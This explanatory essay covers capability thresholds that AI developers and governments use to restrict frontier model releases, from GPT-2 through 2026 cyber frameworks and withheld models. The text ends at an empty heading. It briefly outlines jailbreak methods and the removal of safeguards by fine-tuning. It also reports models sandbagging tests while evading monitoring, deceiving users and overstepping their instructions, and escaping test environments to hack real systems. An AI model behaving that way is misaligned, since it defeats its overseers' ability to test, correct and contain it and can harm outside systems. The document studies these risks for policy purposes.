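# Capability Thresholds as Triggers for Restricting the Release of AI Models

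## Background: models, safeguards and withheld releases

A capability threshold is a stated level of some dangerous ability at which an AI developer or a government treats a model differently from earlier ones. This can mean stronger protections, a delay, release to a short list of customers, or no release. The idea applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable available at the time. Developers have published such thresholds since 2023, and the subject became practical in 2026. In April, the US developer Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to selected partners because of its hacking ability, and in June the US government began to restrict who could use such models. The London policy institute Chatham House, in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), called the government's approach volatile.

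### How a model reaches its users

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. A developer can keep the file on computers it controls and let people send requests over the internet, through a chat application or through an API, which lets a customer's own software use the model. Or it can post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so their release is the step that matters to anyone who wants to restrict it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by experts from many countries, divides the release options into seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot use to models whose weights, training data and code are all freely available.

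A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off accounts, investigate abuse, quickly improve safeguards or shut the model down, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anthropic used this last control in June 2026, when it suspended two of its models for all users the day after a US directive barred foreign nationals from using them. By 1 July, it had restored public access to one of them worldwide.

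None of this works on a downloaded copy of a model. Whoever has the copy can retrain it, remove its protections, build it into other software and pass it on without the developer knowing. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but anyone who saved the file can post it elsewhere. A developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later, whereas an open release cannot be reversed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The paper argues that an open-weight developer should set its triggers lower, because safeguards and access limits reduce some of the risk from a hosted model but little of the risk from a downloaded one.

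Open weights still have large benefits. Outside researchers can inspect the model, organisations can run it without sending private data to anyone, and security teams can adapt it to their own networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Hosting a closed model limits access only if its weights are kept secure, because anyone who stole them would have everything a download gives. The report identified no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but expressed doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

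### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is a measure that limits misuse or harmful action without removing the model's underlying ability. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter users' prompts and the main model's answers, often with smaller AI models, and check accounts for patterns of abuse. They usually combine several of these safeguards because each one sometimes fails.

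A developer can also keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by deleting the relevant material from its training data. According to evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can resist malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. It may also remove useful abilities. It is hard to see how deletion would work for hacking, because much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary programming.

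A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Some jailbreaks are simple, such as writing the request in Morse code or in a language that featured little in the safety training, or putting a few invented examples of the model complying before the real question. Others are harder to detect because they split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and ask for them in separate conversations, so no single request triggers a filter. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, because thousands of people can copy one once it is found. By early 2026 leading models resisted most known jailbreaks, but testers kept finding new ones, and attackers who made repeated attempts still succeeded at a high rate.

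Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, so they don't need a jailbreak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. It argues that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistance can at best make removing them onerous. OpenAI took account of this when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned them for harm itself and reported that even these versions stayed below its high thresholds. This is a sensible way to test a downloadable model, because it measures what the model can do once users have removed its safeguards.

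### Flaws, exploits and dual use

Suppose a mail server reserves a little memory for the sender's name but never checks how long the name is. A very long name spills into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may get the server to run them as instructions. The missing check is a flaw, or vulnerability. The attacker's message is an exploit, meaning code or a method that uses a flaw to do something the system should not allow. A flaw is called a zero-day when the people who could repair it do not know about it, and so have had zero days to fix it. Once they learn of it they can write a patch, which users then need to install before attackers study it and work out how to exploit the flaw.

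Attackers and defenders find the missing check by reading the code in the same way, which is why people call the skill dual-use. They differ in whether they report the flaw afterward. Exploits also have legitimate uses, since a working demonstration often persuades a busy maintainer that a reported flaw is real. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep, built to help researchers find zero-days, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one.

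It is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the answer as partly a matter of choice, depending on who gets access and how fast defenders adopt the tools. It also notes that defenders such as hospitals and power companies are at a disadvantage because they want assurance that an AI tool is reliable before using it in critical systems, and there is no standard way to provide that assurance, whereas criminals can try a tool without it.

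This makes it hard to design safeguards for cyber ability. A filter that blocks every request to find flaws in a piece of code also blocks the people who maintain it. Because it is hard to infer a request's purpose from its wording, some developers have begun to base access on who is asking and to reserve certain products for organisations they have vetted. An organisation with early access to such a restricted model is called a trusted partner.

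### GPT-2, 2019

The practice of withholding language models predates capability thresholds. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write passable paragraphs on many subjects, and did so about half the time on familiar ones. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared the model would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version and withheld the full one.

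OpenAI then began a staged release of GPT-2, putting out larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. In May 2019 it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. It admitted from the start that other groups could reproduce the work, but it wanted to keep their number small for a while and give researchers time to discuss the implications. A few others followed its example. OpenAI noted in August that Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large GPT-2 model, and that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the larger versions of a similar system called Grover.

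OpenAI released the full model that November. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, the next size down 6.72 and the one below that 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gain from the last step as a reason to release the full model. Staged release was useful here because it provided several sizes to compare. A second partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence about the withheld model, because the public had only smaller versions for most of the nine months and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

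OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-2 almost entirely because of what the model could do. Releasing the model meant letting people download it, so OpenAI had no safeguards to rely on instead. It also had not set in advance a level of ability at which it would withhold a model. It made a judgement based on what GPT-2 could write, and described the decision as an experiment.

### The frameworks of 2023 and the Seoul commitments

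By 2023 the leading US companies were selling hosted access to far stronger models, and they began to write down in advance how they would judge whether a model was safe to release. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, crediting the idea to ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed the models of the time at level 2, meaning that they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable for those abilities to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic promised not to deploy a level 3 model if expert adversarial testers found any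 meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, also from 2023, Anthropic highlighted its promise to pause training or delay a launch whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity. OpenAI attributed the early harm in cybersecurity to carrying out attacks, so it left the discovery of flaws out of the lowest rating. The higher ratings combine the two skills. A model would rate high if it could, with tools and without human help, find flaws in well-defended targets and produce working demonstrations of valuable exploits. It would rate critical if it could do the same for zero-days of every severity across all software. OpenAI called these levels speculative.

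OpenAI would score each model before and after applying safeguards, and would deploy it only if the second score was medium or below. A model with high hacking ability could therefore still be deployed if its safeguards lowered the score enough. Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), written at the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes ability as a proxy for risk in such policies, because companies presume that a certain level of ability is intolerable unless they protect against it.

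Governments took up the same approach at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced. The companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

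The commitments were voluntary, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international safety review, said in the UK government's press release that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Companies kept them unevenly. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed six signatories without a framework in late 2025, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu, since renamed Z.AI, later helped write the open-weight framework of November 2026. Companies that did publish frameworks could also revise them. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

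### Why a developer might hold a model back

A developer may withhold a model because its safeguards are weak. Testers find the weaknesses by trying to break the safeguards, and the developer can release the model after fixing and retesting them. A developer may also withhold a model because of what it can do. Testers then have to measure its full ability with refusals switched off, and a better filter does not reduce that ability. The developer can limit who gets the model, or wait until defenders have had time to patch the vulnerabilities it can find.

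A model may also behave badly when nobody has asked it to. Anthropic's first policy covered models that cause destruction by acting autonomously, against their designers' intent. Researchers call what a model tends to do its propensity, and study it by watching how the model acts when left to work. Releasing a model that misbehaves unprompted only to trusted partners solves little, because it may misbehave for an honest user as readily as for a criminal. Such a model needs retraining, or close supervision and tight limits on what it can access.

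A company announcing a delay may cite more than one of these reasons. The 2023 frameworks and the Seoul text mostly treat a dangerous capability as a warning that safeguards are needed. They leave open how often, if ever, the capability alone is enough reason to restrict a model. For example, they do not settle whether a model might be so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human guidance that its developer or a government should limit it however well its safeguards work.

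## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a rule with four parts: an ability, such as breaking into computer networks; a level of that ability; the evidence that will count as reaching that level; and what the developer or government must do in response. If any part is missing, a company can follow the rule and still do more or less what it likes.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, wrote a threshold that sets no level, names no test and commits the company to no particular measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes it as the point where a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats, necessitating strict, proactive measures". That wording could apply to a model that corrects the spelling in a fraudulent email as well as to one that breaks into a bank. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic named sophisticated cyberattacks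 as a concern but admitted that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 without settling either.

Even a threshold that sounds precise can omit important details. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that developers often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert, though the user's skill can determine whether an attack works. Pistillo cites a useful test from UK government guidance, under which several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met the threshold.

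Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that comes close to passing that test. The model attempts a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, using up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The testers fix the supporting software and the number of attempts beforehand. If the model completes the whole attack often enough for the testers to distinguish its success rate from zero, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The rule has to specify the token budget because models do better with more tokens, and a developer could otherwise avoid triggering the rule by allowing too few.

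The proposal is flawed because one completed attack triggers the rule, however many attempts are made. Anterola and colleagues tried to stop one lucky run from triggering it by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, the lower end is above zero after any success. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. The required response is also vague, since "enhanced safeguards" could mean many things, and the researchers say the rule should not decide releases by itself. Still, two laboratories applying the rule to the same model would usually get the same answer, which G42's wording does not allow.

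### What else a threshold can measure

Governments and developers also use thresholds based on something other than capability, such as compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26 operations and required developers of models above it to notify the government and share their safety test results.

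Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and some very large models do nothing dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute only as a first filter to choose which models to examine. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* adds that compute should set only a minimum level of restriction, so a model that tests show to be dangerous should still be treated more strictly even if it used little compute.

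A risk threshold limits how likely a harm may be, given how severe it is. For example, US aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For AI misuse, one can estimate the expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attacks per year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Subtracting the harm that would have happened without the model gives the harm the model adds.

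Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold is the most principled kind of threshold because it deals directly with harm to society. It puts hacking and biological weapons on one scale, so a developer can notice if it is guarding heavily against one and neglecting an equal danger from the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a developer to decide, once it has an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along.

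The estimates are very unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about attackers. For their cyber calculation, Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their estimate of the additional harm from AI scales with this number, so it is uncertain by a factor of ten even before including the uncertainty about what the model adds. Companies can exploit such uncertainty to produce the low estimate they want. Other industries don't provide an agreed limit on risk either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

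Capability thresholds are a compromise between thresholds based on compute and thresholds based on risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes them as more closely tied to danger than compute and easier to measure than risk. METR found them in nine of twelve company policies, making them the most common type. Their weakness is that harm also depends on other things, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well their targets can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers tend to consider whether a capability could cause a catastrophe but not how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

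Their solution is to use risk to set the capability threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then works out how a capability could lead to harm, finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, and puts the threshold there. Day-to-day decisions rely mainly on capability tests. This division of labour seems right to me, but developers have mostly not decided how much risk is acceptable.

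*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 16% on setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not explicitly tied its capability thresholds to that definition.

For an outcome threshold, the developer names a catastrophe and checks whether the model would make it possible. Meta's thresholds, for example, depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios. The Frontier Model Forum sees an advantage in this approach for dual-use abilities, because the developer can concentrate on the disasters it wants to prevent. The word "uniquely" creates a problem, however, because once one company has released a dangerous model, a second company's equally dangerous model no longer enables anything unique.

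The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the result "risk creep". Suppose a developer may not raise the yearly chance of some attack by more than five percentage points. Six models that each add four points would all pass, but together they would add 24. Using a fixed date as the baseline for every model avoids this. Anthropic used 2023 when judging a model before safeguards, and OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021. However, a developer may then have to hold back a model even when its rivals already offer the same abilities.

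A propensity threshold limits what a model tends to do, such as how often it deceives its users. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to define measurable risk tiers by capability and lets them add propensities. A propensity threshold can catch unprompted misbehaviour, which a test of ability may miss. But tendencies vary with the setting, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Tendencies are also hard to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

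### One model, five verdicts

A hypothetical developer has trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and plans to offer it to 40 vetted companies. It expects criminals to gain access through a few stolen accounts and attempt 20 additional attacks a year. If a tenth of those attacks succeed and each success costs $30 million, the expected harm is $60 million a year. The figures and limits here and below are invented, except for the EU's compute threshold.

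| Type of threshold | Limit | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^25 training operations | 8 × 10^24 | Not crossed |
| Capability | One completed network attack in ten attempts | Three completed | Crossed |
| Risk | $1 billion of additional expected harm a year | $60 million | Not crossed |
| Outcome | Makes possible a blackout of several weeks that existing tools could not cause | Existing tools could already cause one | Not crossed |
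| Propensity | Exceeds its instructions in 5 of 1,000 tasks | 12 of 1,000 | Crossed |

Now suppose the developer opens the model to the public and expects 2,000 additional attacks instead of 20. The expected harm rises to $6 billion and the model crosses the risk threshold, even though the model is the same. Better account checks could reduce the expected harm again, but they would not change the capability or propensity results.

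Real frameworks differ in the same way. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's High cyber threshold, which describes an ability, without crossing Google DeepMind's, which requires additional expected harm on a severe scale. An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the threshold measures.

### Two levels

A developer with a single threshold has to choose between acting early on models that may be harmless and acting late on models that may be dangerous. Many industries use two thresholds. In the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler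 and colleagues trace this approach to a British workplace safety law of 1974. Critics say the approach is vague and can stifle innovation.

In AI, a lower capability threshold triggers more tests or stronger safeguards, and a higher one triggers a halt. Under the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair, because OpenAI describes the capabilities in some detail but judges for itself what counts as "sufficiently" minimized.

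Reaching the higher level also rarely requires a developer to stop unconditionally. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. It defines these conditions as promises to stop if a model gains the capability before adequate safeguards are in place. Meta, for instance, would stop developing a model that reached its critical level if the company could not mitigate the risk. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

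The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a sequence. Tests first show whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer judges whether the risk left after safeguards, called the residual risk, is acceptable. This second threshold measures risk, so safeguards can help a developer meet it, but they could not satisfy a cap on ability itself. OpenAI moved towards such a cap in November 2026, when its *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

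### Safety margins and the burden of proof

A test shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test. Users may later get more out of it with better tools or more computing time. In research that Anterola and colleagues cite, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on the simulated network attack by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, by acting while test results are still some way below the level it fears. The margin has to cover whatever improvement users might achieve before the next round of tests.

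OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes a stricter approach. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the developer must act unless it can show that the model falls short of the threshold. Ambiguous results therefore count against release, and a developer can't avoid having to act by testing less.

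The standard has drawbacks. A developer may put expensive safeguards on a harmless model, and outsiders learn less from hearing that a model is "over the threshold" if this may only mean that the tests were inconclusive. It helps when a company distinguishes suspicion from a finding, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. It first announced that the model might reach Critical, then gathered more evidence and concluded that it did. But although OpenAI has to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it also decides for itself whether it has done so, by what it calls a holistic judgement of the evidence.

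OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes extending the burden of proof to training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called that an aspiration because new abilities can emerge in ways that are hard to predict.

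### A hard case: GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting the actions it had taken.

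OpenAI tested this powerful model and withheld it, which resembles applying a capability threshold, but the reason it gave was the model's behaviour. Retraining the model to be honest and stay within its instructions would have removed that reason, whereas a capability threshold would still have applied if the model's abilities were intact. OpenAI released the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, that same month, although it had crossed the company's highest cyber threshold.

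The decision therefore relied on a propensity trigger, which looks incomplete from the outside. OpenAI had evidence and a response, and its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of a model. However, the loss-of-control tiers in its May framework mostly describe abilities, such as evading monitoring, and set no rate of deception at which to stop. Doing worse than the last model is a clear warning sign but a poor fixed limit, because the comparison changes with each release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing as part of internal deployment.

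A model's ability still affects how much a bad tendency matters. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help. A model that works alone for longer has more chances to overstep and fewer people watching it, so the same rate of misbehaviour can cause more damage. The EU code would let a company account for this in a threshold, for example by tolerating less overstepping from models that can work unsupervised for days.

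## Developers' cyber thresholds and the releases they held back

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each restricted a model on safety grounds in 2026. Anthropic acted first, keeping its model from the public in April. It had no cyber threshold at the time, having dropped cyberattacks as a category in its policy six weeks earlier. OpenAI and Google already had written cyber thresholds when they restricted their models, but OpenAI still released a model that had crossed its highest one.

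### OpenAI: High and Critical

In 2026, OpenAI applied its *Preparedness Framework* from April 2025, and a companion text on legal compliance published that May kept it as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has two levels for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in practice. A model equipped with tools is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

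OpenAI rates a capability High if it makes existing dangers considerably worse, and Critical if it creates a way to cause severe harm that has "no ready precedent". Its examples for Critical are attacks on military systems, industrial systems and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI must secure a High model while developing it and add safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. Before using the model widely inside the company, OpenAI must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not written that standard in 2025, and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

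OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard, so the halt is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership can reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's framework sets no limit on capability itself. According to its change log, reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. Its list of possible safeguards includes "trust-based access", which means giving the model only to people unlikely to misuse it. A partner-only release is therefore one way to make a dangerous model acceptable under OpenAI's rules.

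### Google: one cyber level

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The 17 April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has only one for cyber. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it, and Google measures it against a world with no generative AI. Because harm is part of the definition, Google has to estimate who would attack whom, and how successfully, before it can tell whether a model has reached the level.

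The April version also added lower levels that call for lighter measures. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that humans might lose control of, but not hacking.

Google tests its models with early-warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold below the critical level. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Experts then study the model more closely, and Google usually adds safeguards. It may instead move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Once a model reaches the critical level, Google has to write a safety case, and an internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk before an external release. Google can skip the full capability assessment for a small release to trusted testers if the same body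 accepts the risk of that release.

Google's rules for development are lighter than OpenAI's. Google has to protect the weights, but it does not require safeguards against misuse during internal use or further training. It argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might abuse a model. That is reasonable for employees, but it doesn't address a model that breaks into other systems during a test. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others had escaped internal test environments over the summer, in some cases hacking real systems. Google deals with this risk through separate levels for stealth and for automated AI research. OpenAI ties its development safeguards to hacking ability, which seems to fit these incidents better.

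Google's choice of security standard is also open to question. Google concedes that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but the standard it recommends is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google thinks more security would hold back innovation too much, given that defenders can automate and society can adapt if the model leaks. The strength of this argument depends on how fast hospitals and power companies install patches.

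### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic replaced its 2023 policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the company no longer promised to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Transformer that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that neither had followed. He also argued that Anthropic does more good at the frontier, where it can study the strongest models and has a platform to call for regulation. If it stopped while others continued, he said, it would lose credibility on the risks.

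Holden Karnofsky, one of the originators of such policies, gave a different reason. He said the old commitments had put pressure on staff to understate what models could do in internal risk assessments, and had not improved safety much. An episode from earlier that month makes this plausible. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Pressure is most likely to influence a subjective assessment when one of the possible conclusions would stop the company's work.

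Transformer's Shakeel Hashim accepted that Anthropic would not make the world much safer by withholding a model if others were releasing equally dangerous ones, but he still found the change disquieting. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and Hashim thought "will not" was more accurate. He took the episode as proof that voluntary commitments don't work.

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish roadmaps of its safety goals, along with Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.1, issued on 2 April, clarified that the company remained free to pause development even where the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2, issued later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of Anthropic's board, to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

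### Allowances for what rivals do

All three companies allow themselves to act differently if competitors are less careful. Anthropic says it will keep to its original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its rivals. Such a lead is hard to check, even for Anthropic, because a company seldom knows what its rivals have built but not yet released.

OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has released an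 open-weight model, because anyone can strip out that model's safeguards and almost any protection is stronger. The main constraint is therefore the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges itself.

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It can do this without a public announcement.

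When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it normally considers whether other companies' public models have similar abilities and weaker protections, because its own release would then add little risk. It may relax its security standard for the same reason. Google warns that some of its measures will protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. It doesn't promise to say when a rival's model has influenced a decision, so outsiders may never learn that Google has relaxed its standard.

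### What outside reviewers made of the frameworks

Reviewers have mostly complained about who applies the rules. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April text, found the framework better than its predecessor, mainly because of the new lower levels and a stronger security standard. But it called the governance section thin and said the framework still relied on Google's internal judgement, with little outside accountability. The 2025 review that scored OpenAI poorly on setting a risk tolerance raised a similar concern, since outsiders can't show that a company has accepted too much risk if it hasn't said how much it accepts.

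The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the framework's High cyber level vague and objects to the word "automating", since a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automated anything. It describes the Critical level as "extremely high". That description was reasonable in 2025, but OpenAI had a model at that level less than 17 months after publishing the framework.

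According to the post, cyber misuse of hosted models was only a limited worry, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before it became large-scale, and the company could then withdraw the model. This is a good argument about fraud or clumsy attacks, but it is weaker for zero-days, because an attacker who uses the model to find one still has it after the developer closes the account.

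### Four restrictions

The table lists the four cyber-related or unexplained restrictions of 2026. It leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because of how the model behaved.

| Model | Date | What the developer did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April | Limited it to selected companies | Capability |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7 August to 3 September | Slowed development, then released it with the strongest cyber functions held back | Both |
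| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September | Withheld it from the public for the time being | "Safety concerns" |
| Anthropic's next frontier model | 30 November | Delayed release by six weeks and limited use by employees | Safeguards |

### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026), Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking ability. Axios described Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model, although in 2019 OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 only with partners. OpenAI was already preparing a cybersecurity product for a small set of its own partners.

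Anthropic almost certainly chose this restriction without its policy requiring it. Anterola and colleagues report that the company had dropped cyberattacks from the policy in February. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy shows revised thresholds that spring for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but no new one for cyber, and it doesn't mention Mythos Preview. Version 3.1, published five days before the announcement, reiterated that Anthropic could hold back its work even when no rule required it. One of the remaining thresholds could in principle also have applied to the model, but Anthropic gave hacking as its reason.

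Mythos Preview is the clearest example in 2026 of a developer restricting a model because of its capabilities, but it is a poor example of a capability threshold because Anthropic had not fixed a level, a test or a response in advance. GPT-2 was similar in this respect. A company can make a good decision this way, but outsiders cannot predict its next decision or object if a later model with the same abilities is treated differently.

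### GPT-6 Astra

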